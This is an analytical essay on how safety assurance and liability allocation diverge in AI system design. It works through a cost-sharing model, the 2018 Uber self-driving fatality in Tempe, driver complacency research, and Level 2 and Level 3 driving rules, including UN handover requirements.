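# Where safety assurance and blame allocation conflict in the design of AI systems

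## Two aims: evidence that a system is safe, and a way to decide who is at fault

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that steers a car or advises a doctor can injure people, and two separate practices address this risk. Safety assurance means producing evidence and argument, before and during use, that the system's risk is acceptably low, and engineers do most of this work. Blame allocation means deciding after a harm who must answer for it, which is mostly done by courts, regulators and the press.

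Some design features matter to both aims. A system can keep a log of what it did, give reasons for its output, or wait for human sign-off, meaning that a person must approve what it does or be ready to override it. Such features often help with both safety and accountability, and laws and company policies often require them for both purposes as if they always did. But a human reviewer can make it easy to say who was at fault and still catch few of the machine's errors.

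### Evidence that a system is safe

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the usual definitions in safety engineering: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In an automated car, a camera that low sunlight can blind is a hazard. The car approaching a crossing with its camera blinded is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how often this happens and how serious the injuries are.

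Engineers first define the system and its setting, then look for hazards and remove the ones they can, for example by keeping the car off roads with crossings. For the rest, they try to make harm less likely or less severe. Some risk always remains, and a "risk owner" has to accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Engineers record each hazard, and what they have done about it, in a hazard log.

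All this goes into a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965, and it later spread to aviation, cars and healthcare. Ryan, Porter and colleagues describe its structure in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. A top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is split into narrower ones, such as that the software tests are complete and satisfied, and each narrower claim is supported by evidence such as a test report. A regulator or independent assessor then reviews the whole case. Feakins and colleagues stress that the case should develop along with the system, from early design to decommissioning. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only rubber-stamps decisions already taken.

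Much of the evidence consists of rates. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the proper way to compare safety is to count accidents in a given activity over the same period of operation. This requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, which is often missing. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, point out that the public US crash reports on automated vehicles lack such measures.

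Measuring the rate of a rare harm also requires a very large amount of data. Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (first published in 2014) cites a calculation that an automated vehicle must drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver. For fatal crashes, the distance is 300 million miles. If crashes occur at random and the vehicle crashes as often as human drivers do, its chance of driving k times the average distance between crashes without having one is e to the power of minus k, which falls to 1 per cent when k is about 4.6. The vehicle must therefore drive, without a crash, about 4.6 times the average distance that human drivers cover per crash.

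Deciding what is safe enough takes moral judgment as well as numbers. ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) compare ISO 26262 with UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. Companies that follow ISO 26262 tend to check hazards one at a time, while UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risk of the whole vehicle.

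A good reason to assess the whole system is that parts that each work as designed can still combine to cause an accident, and an added safeguard can cause one too. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in the new aircraft in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

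A good benchmark score describes only the model, so it cannot establish that the deployed system is safe. That system also includes anyone who signs off on the model's output. Suppose a model errs in 1 case in 100 and a reviewer, working alone, catches 9 in 10 such errors. That would leave 1 uncaught error in 1,000 cases, but only if the reviewer is as alert when working with the model as when working alone. People are often less alert with a machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough checking. Testing the model and the reviewer separately would not reveal this bias, which arises when the two work together.

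### Deciding who answers for a harm

The word "responsible" has several meanings that are distinct in law. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being liable to a legal sanction, and being morally answerable. An AI system can cause a death, but no legal system treats it as a person, so only a human being or an institution can be held liable. Causing harm is also never enough by itself to make someone liable or blameworthy. People confuse causing harm with being to blame for it so readily that NHS England advises its patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause". Some countries go further and set up no-blame investigations, which are meant only to prevent a recurrence.

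Most claims for compensation after an accident fall under tort, the law of civil wrongs. The main basis for these claims is negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lies within the scope of the duty. On causation, courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. That test alone would make people liable for every remote consequence of their actions, so legal systems add limits. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, find that all the areas of law they compare limit liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen. This limit is hard to apply to AI systems that behave in ways their own makers did not expect.

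Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to show that anyone was at fault, only that the defendant is legally responsible for the source of the danger and that it caused the harm. Product liability, a maker's legal duty to compensate for harm from a defective product, is often strict, and the defect can lie in the design or in poor warnings. It protects victims less than the name suggests. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains that under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The maker is not liable if the defect arose after the product left its hands, or if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. Both defences help makers whose software keeps learning after sale.

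One accident can support several legal claims. If a doctor injures a patient by following a faulty AI recommendation, the patient may sue the doctor for negligence and the toolmaker for a defective product. The hospital may also have to pay, because an employer is liable for torts its employees commit at work even when it did nothing wrong itself (vicarious liability). In many places the court then assigns each party a percentage of the fault. The toolmaker in turn relies on data suppliers, model developers and integrators, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information about how companies manage risk is not public.

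In practice, the person closest to a failure tends to get the blame. Scholars call this person a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for a system over which they had little control, and a "liability sink" when they, usually as a clinician, bear the legal liability for its errors. Porter and colleagues suggest that legal liability falls on the nearest operator because that person is often the easiest to sue.

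### Why the two aims ought to agree

Tort law compensates victims, but lawmakers and economists also expect it to make people careful. A company that pays nothing for accidents has little financial reason to prevent them. If it has to pay for the harm, it will spend on precautions until another pound would prevent less than a pound of harm, which is also where society would want it to stop. In the legal economist Steven Shavell's version of this argument, liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the least cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this version to AI agents.

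*Operational Agency* (2026) makes the same argument about AI developers. Claimants can obtain a developer's design records in litigation, and those records matter in deciding liability, so the developer gains by building safety in from the start instead of adding it after an accident. As Ryan and colleagues point out, someone who has diligently assessed the risks and followed good practice has a defence wherever liability depends on fault. A company can therefore use the same assurance records to persuade a regulator before launch and to defend itself afterwards.

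Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often unwarranted for widely sold products, where market forces and regulation are already relatively strong, and note that getting one dollar to a victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They object to the size and cost of liability's incentive for safety, but give no reason to think that liability ever pushes a designer towards the more dangerous option.

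### How they come apart

There are three such reasons, and the simplest is that assurance concerns rates while blame concerns one event. Suppose a new system cuts road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 50. Nobody can identify the 50 people it saved, but the families of the 50 who died can go to court, where each case depends on what the car did in one crash. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls slowly through stop signs when it classifies the junction as clear, and suppose that this reduces rear-end collisions enough to improve safety overall. If the car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, its maker still faces a claim for negligent driving.

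Koopman and Widen see this as more than a defect of the law. If total deaths halved while pedestrian deaths doubled, many people would call the result unacceptable, and Koopman and Widen would include limits on such outcomes in the definition of safety. Their definition brings the two aims closer together, since a car that must obey stop signs to count as safe will also be easier to defend in court. But in some cases it gives up the lowest total harm to do so.

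The next reason is that a design choice can change who pays as well as how much harm occurs. Let C be the cost of a maker's precautions, H the expected harm that remains, in the same unit of money, and s the share of that harm that the law charges to the maker. A maker that looks only at its own bill minimises

C + sH

while society, which bears all the harm whoever ends up paying, does best where

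C + H

is smallest. If s equals 1 for every design, the two sums are identical, which is the deterrence argument in its purest form. If s is a constant below 1, the maker spends too little: a precaution that costs 6 and prevents harm worth 10 is a good buy for society and a bad one for a maker that pays half. Even so, such a maker never prefers the more harmful of two equally costly designs. For that, s has to vary with the design.

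Human sign-off is an obvious way to make it vary. In this invented example, a maker can choose between two safeguards that cost the same, and each harm costs one unit.

| Safeguard | Harms per million uses (H) | Maker's share (s) | Maker's bill (sH) | Left to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Human sign-off | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

With the automatic check, there is nobody else to blame, so the maker pays for all the harm, a bill of 5. With sign-off, more people are harmed, but a court puts 70 per cent of the fault on the person who approved the output or on that person's employer. The maker then pays 30 per cent of 9, or 2.7, so it prefers the more harmful design. At these rates of harm, it will prefer sign-off whenever that reduces its share of the fault to less than five ninths.

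An economist will object that the hospital's liability lowers the price the maker can charge. A hospital that expects to pay the remaining 6.3 will offer 6.3 less for the second design. Counting that lost revenue, the maker's cost rises to 9, so the safer design is the better choice for the maker. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harm Caused by Consumers to Others*, prove a similar result, that if consumers have enough money to pay damages, it is more efficient for them to bear the cost of the harm they do to others than for the manufacturer to bear it.

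The reply is strong for large, well-informed buyers and weaker for others. A buyer who cannot pay a judgment has no reason to offer less for the product because of it. The 2003 draft of Hay and Spier's paper lists "inadequate safety features" among the consequences of insolvent consumers, and in the published version the manufacturer covers whatever such consumers cannot. Buyers also have to know the rates of harm. In the example, the maker changes its decision only if buyers foresee at least 2.3 of the 6.3 units, a little over a third, and few buyers of an AI tool can tell 5 harms in a million from 9. Sometimes the person harmed is not the buyer. The price a hospital is willing to pay does not reflect a nurse's lost licence, or a loss that stays with the victim because no claim succeeds, unless someone makes the hospital pay for it.

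Setting s at 1 for the maker in every case would not be enough either. A hospital that pays nothing has less reason to train its reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts any of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. It also argues that present law holds the wrong party liable, because the person who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the layer that caused the error is not.

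The remaining reason is that courts judge only what the parties can prove, which mostly means what somebody recorded. There is usually little record of how alert a reviewer was on the day in question. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) observes that outsiders can check procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but that procedure is a poor proxy for the ability to catch errors. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a stake in the subject. A company that wants to do well in court has reason to spend on documented training before it spends on improving reviewers' ability to catch errors.

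Safety records can also be used as evidence of fault. Engineers write a safety case to find risks and say who must deal with them. After an accident, as Ryan and colleagues note, lawyers and courts use it to look back at what happened. If a hazard log lists a danger and explains why the team accepted it, a court may take it as proof of diligence or as proof that the company foresaw the harm. Engineers cannot know in advance which reading will prevail. Writing less down is the cautious course for the company, but it is worse for the next design team. Safety practitioners try to counter this with a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear of blame, but an employer's promise of fair treatment does not bind a claimant's lawyer.

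### The argument that the conflict is not deep

Burton and colleagues, six authors from engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, make the main opposing argument. They describe three gaps that arise when a machine takes over decisions.

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend and what their specification states. One example is AI Clinician, a research system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The intention is to cure the patient, but the system uses 48 recorded variables to compute which dose is likely to move the patient towards a higher-scoring state. It may suggest more fluid when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already has too much.

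The responsibility gap, an idea from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, appears when a system causes harm but nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve moral blame.

A liability gap appears when no one has a legal duty to compensate the victim, who is left to bear the loss. If a delivery firm's driver carelessly hits someone, the firm is vicariously liable. But if the firm replaces the driver with a machine, it may have no tort to answer for, since a machine cannot commit one. Britain has closed this gap for automated vehicles by making the insurer pay, but that solution does not cover other machines.

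The paper traces all three gaps to the same causes: a complex and unpredictable setting, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. These causes also make safety hard to assure, and the paper concludes that work on any of the gaps can inform assurance. Its best example is a design exercise based on reflective equilibrium, a method taken from the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers, people who know the setting and perhaps a lawyer consider borderline situations, such as whether a car may break the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They compare their judgments with their principles and with what is technically feasible, and revise each until they fit together. The exercise produces a fuller specification, which improves safety. It also ensures that the designers understood and chose the behaviour, which makes it fairer to hold them answerable.

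Their position on liability is closer to the C + sH model than it first appears. They say that the liability gap rewards firms for replacing employees with machines even where the machines are more dangerous, and that it encourages a reduction in safety measures. But they blame a legal rule that a legislature could change. They argue that tort law should be "tech neutral", so that the user of a machine owes what an employer would owe if an employee had done the same harm. In the model, this means s should no longer depend on whether the firm uses a machine or an employee.

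If legislatures did that, one large source of divergence would shrink, though a maker could still design its system to shift liability to customers. The proposal does less about the other two sources. A court would still be judging one person's injury, not a rate of harm. As for records, Burton and colleagues want the safety case to set out the moral and legal responsibilities of designer, operator and user. That would expose gaps in responsibility before anyone was harmed, but it would also let a maker state, in the document a court is likely to read first, that the doctor was responsible for the final check.

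## The Uber test car in Tempe: a backup driver as safeguard and as defendant

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the backup driver. She had to watch the car and take over if it went wrong, but she did not have to approve its actions. Uber relied on her to keep the test safe, and she was the only person prosecutors charged.

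The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) carried out a no-blame investigation. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's own data.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

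| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
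| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gentle slowing is planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

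The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, from about 350 feet away. But Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road.

Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second to check that the hazard was real or let the driver act, but it gave the driver no warning when the delay began. Afterwards, it braked up to those limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an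 alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the software's limits on braking, and the four seconds lost to misclassification mattered more than either. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once but kept to its limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The road surface allowed braking at 0.92 g, and a car braking that hard from the first instant would have stopped in about 21 metres. Real brakes take time to reach full force, but they could have slowed the car far more than the software allowed.

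The Volvo also had a factory system that warned of collisions and braked automatically. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those results may overstate the system's performance, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the system was designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed that night. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course, the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo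 on which braking command would take priority, and the two systems were running together.

### What the driver was doing, and what Uber had left to her

Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this loop 73 times with the software in control. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads that night looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react.

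Streaming records showed a television programme playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, that she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, but no trial settled whether this was true.

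Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note how the software behaved. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make note-taking easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

Uber had reason to know that its drivers used phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 of them breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It checked video from the driver-facing camera infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. In the middle of this period, it stopped putting a second operator in the car, the person best placed to notice phone use. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

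After the crash, the same camera supplied much of the evidence about the backup driver's behaviour. It could have helped both to prevent crashes and to assign blame, but Uber used it almost entirely for discipline after the event. When testing resumed, the company fitted cameras that sound a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. A live warning does not reduce the evidence available to a court, so the two aims did not have to conflict here.

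### The causes and the charges

The NTSB has to name a probable cause, and it named the driver's inattention. It listed failures by the company and the state among the contributing factors.

| | NTSB finding | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
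| Uber | Contributed: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, no adequate measures against complacency | No criminal charge; settled with Herzberg's family |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributed: insufficient oversight of testing | None |
| Herzberg | Contributed: crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | None |

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons. Polk also advised the police to have an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so the case went back to Maricopa County.

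A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. The county attorney presented it as a case of distracted driving, according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. The charge carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, which can become a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

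In *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, the lawyer Phillip Morgan, writing with McDermid and Porter, thought that a prosecution of Uber was probably hopeless. Companies are hard to convict of manslaughter, and in Britain the prosecution has to show fault among senior managers. A claim for compensation was much easier. If Vasquez was negligent, Uber was likely to be vicariously liable as her employer, so the family could seek damages without proving anything about the software.

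The C + sH model can explain only part of the case. Uber both built the system and employed the driver, so its share of the compensation, s, stayed close to 1 whether the fault lay with the software or the driver. Uber could not expect to save on damages by relying on Vasquez, but it did save on precautions, C, because one driver per car costs less than two. Uber could not have taken over the criminal record Vasquez received for the crash, even if it had wanted to.

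### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) and describes someone blamed for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, and it can arise by accident or by intention.

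The idea grew out of the history of aviation. Autopilots took over more and more of the flying, but pilots stayed formally in command and were still blamed for crashes. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control while flying by hand. Much of the public criticism fell on the pilots, though the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

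Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had little influence over the software, the disabled brakes or the staffing, but she did have a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, make the stronger claim that Uber deliberately moved the blame onto her. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they argue that the police left much of the investigation to Uber, and that Uber settled with the family within ten days to keep damaging documents out of court. These are the arguments of a defense team, and no jury tested them because Vasquez pleaded guilty. But the blame could have fallen on her even if nobody intended it, because prosecutors look for an individual who did something clearly wrong, and Uber's failures were spread across many people whose names never became public.

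### How long people can watch a machine that rarely fails

The NTSB reviewed research on simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation, and concluded that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They detect fewer failures when failures are rare, so the more reliable a system is, the less attentive its supervisor tends to be. This is usually called automation complacency, and it is closely related to the automation bias found in clinicians. Complacency is weaker when the task is simple, which counts against Uber's decision to give the driver a second job.

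How quickly attention fades is less certain. Car-industry experts and cognitive psychologists told McDermid and Porter that a person who only monitors can concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes at most, but this range is wide and based on opinion rather than measurement. Vasquez had been monitoring for 19 minutes since she last took control.

McDermid and Porter describe a Volvo experiment that gives firmer numbers. Volvo told drivers that their automated car would not respond to emergencies and that they would have to brake, then put them in an emergency. A third braked promptly. Another third braked late, after waiting to see what the car would do, and the rest never braked because they did not want to interfere. McDermid and Porter caution that this is a single data point. The drivers had just been warned, however, so ignorance of the car's limits cannot explain the result, and distraction cannot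 explain why some of them waited to see what the car would do.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that its software was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. The car did not warn her of the later failure, and she missed it. Even a warning at the moment the software recognised the emergency would have given her only 1.2 seconds, far less than drivers generally need to retake control.

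### Whether the driver deserved the blame

The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. The evidence for this view is good. She knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, and its policy was to dismiss drivers who used them. The NTSB described her 26.5-second look away as deliberate. Video shows her putting a phone at the bottom of the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so if she was watching television, boredom on that trip was not the cause. Research on complacency explains why a supervisor's mind wanders, but complacency is a weaker excuse for someone who brings something else to watch.

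McDermid and Porter reply that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. If people in general cannot monitor a reliable machine for long, it is unfair to punish one of them for failing. This is a good defense against a charge of daydreaming, but it is weaker here because Vasquez could have left the phone alone. Still, 73 uneventful loops may have taught her that looking away was harmless.

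Her lawyers also objected that the grand jury compared her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of with a reasonable person monitoring an automated one. Their standard seems correct, and it makes the dispute about the phones decisive. A reasonable monitor might well glance at messages from an employer that had just merged two jobs into one, but would not follow a television programme. The plea bargain did not settle which of these she was doing, and the fairness of her conviction depends most on that fact.

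In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York used the crash to test a method for mapping responsibility. They first drew a diagram of who had which task; for instance, Uber had to analyse the risks of an experimental system and the driver had to watch for collisions. They then labelled each task that went wrong with a word such as "late", "insufficient" or "missing", and traced how each failure affected the people who relied on that task. Finally, they marked whether each actor caused the failure, was morally responsible for it or was legally liable.

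On their map, insufficient risk analysis led to weak software, which led to a late warning, which left the driver with more of the risk. They list four failings by Uber that contributed to the death: its monitoring of drivers, its risk analysis, the disabled brakes and its safety culture. They mark liability for each as "not tested" and call the settlement a missed opportunity to find out how civil law treats such systems.

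Ryan and colleagues' moral verdicts are less convincing. They hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, because staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. That may excuse individual engineers, but it is an odd excuse for Uber as an institution, which is the actor on their diagram and created the pressure. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and that they already knew the outcome. The diagram is more useful before an accident, and in this case it could have shown that several safeguards all depended on one person.

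### How much credit a backup driver should get

Vasquez could be at fault and still have been a predictable weak point. Even if a court decides that she could have kept watching the road, a safety case still needs an estimate of how often backup drivers actually do.

Backup drivers prevent crashes. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software handled badly. Yet in the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with the software in control, no test car had hit a pedestrian. The drivers probably deserve much of the credit, though the figures don't show how much was due to them rather than to the software or to pedestrians' caution.

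If the software makes dangerous errors at a rate f, and the driver catches a share c of them, the rate of harm is

f(1 − c)

The research on complacency implies that c falls along with f, so an early estimate of c would be too high once the software improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99 per cent of them. Better software makes one every 10,000 miles, but drivers who have come to trust it catch only 90 per cent. Both versions cause one harmful event every 100,000 miles, even though the better software makes a tenth as many errors.

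Video can put an upper limit on c. A driver who looks away 34 per cent of the time, as Vasquez did, can catch at most 66 per cent of hazards that arise at random moments and need an immediate response. That would cut the harm to about a third at best. The true value of c would be lower, since some people who are watching the road still brake late or not at all, as the Volvo experiment found. Uber had the footage to make this estimate for its whole fleet before the fatal crash.

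Uber's changes afterwards were mostly ways to raise c or depend on it less. It put a second person back in the car, limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift with a break after two, and lowered its top test speed from 45 mph to 25. It also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. A safety case could reasonably rely more on a driver in these conditions, especially if the company kept measuring its drivers' attentiveness.

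Arizona had required no such evidence. An order its governor signed 17 days before the crash required a company testing an empty car to state in writing that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if its software failed. A company that kept a person in the car did not have to submit anything, so the state in effect treated an occupied seat as a sufficient safeguard. In its July 2018 guidance, Pennsylvania asked companies how they would deal with inattentive drivers, and for tests above 25 mph it wanted either a second person in the front or enhanced training for the driver. Its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance.

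## Mercedes and BMW give up eyes-off driving: who is liable when the car drives

Carmakers that sell driver assistance rely on their customers to supervise the car, a job Uber paid and trained people to do in its test cars. For a few years, Mercedes-Benz and BMW also sold systems that let the driver stop watching the road. In early 2026, both companies replaced them in their updated flagship models with systems that work on far more roads but need constant supervision.

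### Two levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it throughout, even with hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away until the car issues a transition demand, a request to take back control within a set time. Carmakers call their most capable Level 2 systems "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", but the driver still has to supervise them.

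Who is likely to be liable also depends on whether the system is Level 2 or Level 3. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, the announcement of its eyes-off system, makes the driver responsible "at all times" at Level 2. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's approval rules for Level 2 systems, does the same. According to the market analysts S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards.

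That is a fair rule of thumb, but SAE's levels are engineering categories and national laws differ. In Germany, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for injuries it causes, so the keeper's insurer usually pays first at either level and may then try to recover the money from the maker. Britain also makes the insurer pay, and it protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. In the United States, the rules vary by state. China appears ready to make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*).

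### How a Level 3 car hands back control

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. A handover has five steps:

1. The car detects a limit. It may know of the limit in advance, such as a motorway exit, or meet it unexpectedly, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. A fault also counts, and so does a driver who unbuckles, leaves the seat or seems to be asleep.
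2. The car issues a transition demand, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also shuts off any film or email on its own screens.
3. The car keeps driving while it waits. Within four seconds, it must make the warning stronger and add a vibration.
4. The driver takes hold of the wheel. The car gives up control once it confirms that the driver is paying attention, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors.
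5. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a fallback stop, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes fairly gently, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane, or in a safer place if it can change lanes by itself. After a severe failure, it may start this stop immediately.

The ten seconds help only with limits the car can foresee. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rules allow, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop at the gentle rate. For a known exit, it must issue the demand more than 500 metres ahead. But at that speed its sensors need to detect obstacles only 150 metres ahead, which is about four seconds of driving. If an obstacle appears at that distance, the car has to respond on its own, with full braking if necessary. Uber's software held back its brakes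 for a second partly to let the driver act. The maker of a Level 3 car cannot count on the driver in any sudden emergency, so it has to show that the car can handle such emergencies without the driver's help.

The handover also gives the driver an incentive to delay taking over. The car is still driving six seconds into a takeover demand, so a driver who is only just putting down a book would be hard to blame for a crash at that moment. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds and swerves into another car has taken over the driving, and the car's recorder will show it. Depending on national law, the driver who tried to help could be in a worse legal position than the one who did nothing.

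### How quickly and how well drivers respond

The average driver needs much less than ten seconds to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports their mean as 2.72 seconds. The individual averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people tend to use the time they have. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven.

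Drivers are slower to take back control when they are holding a device or doing a visual task, both of which Level 3 is meant to allow. They respond faster to sounds and vibrations than to a visual signal alone. One earlier review judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another found that ten seconds seemed adequate. The UN's minimum therefore has reasonable support.

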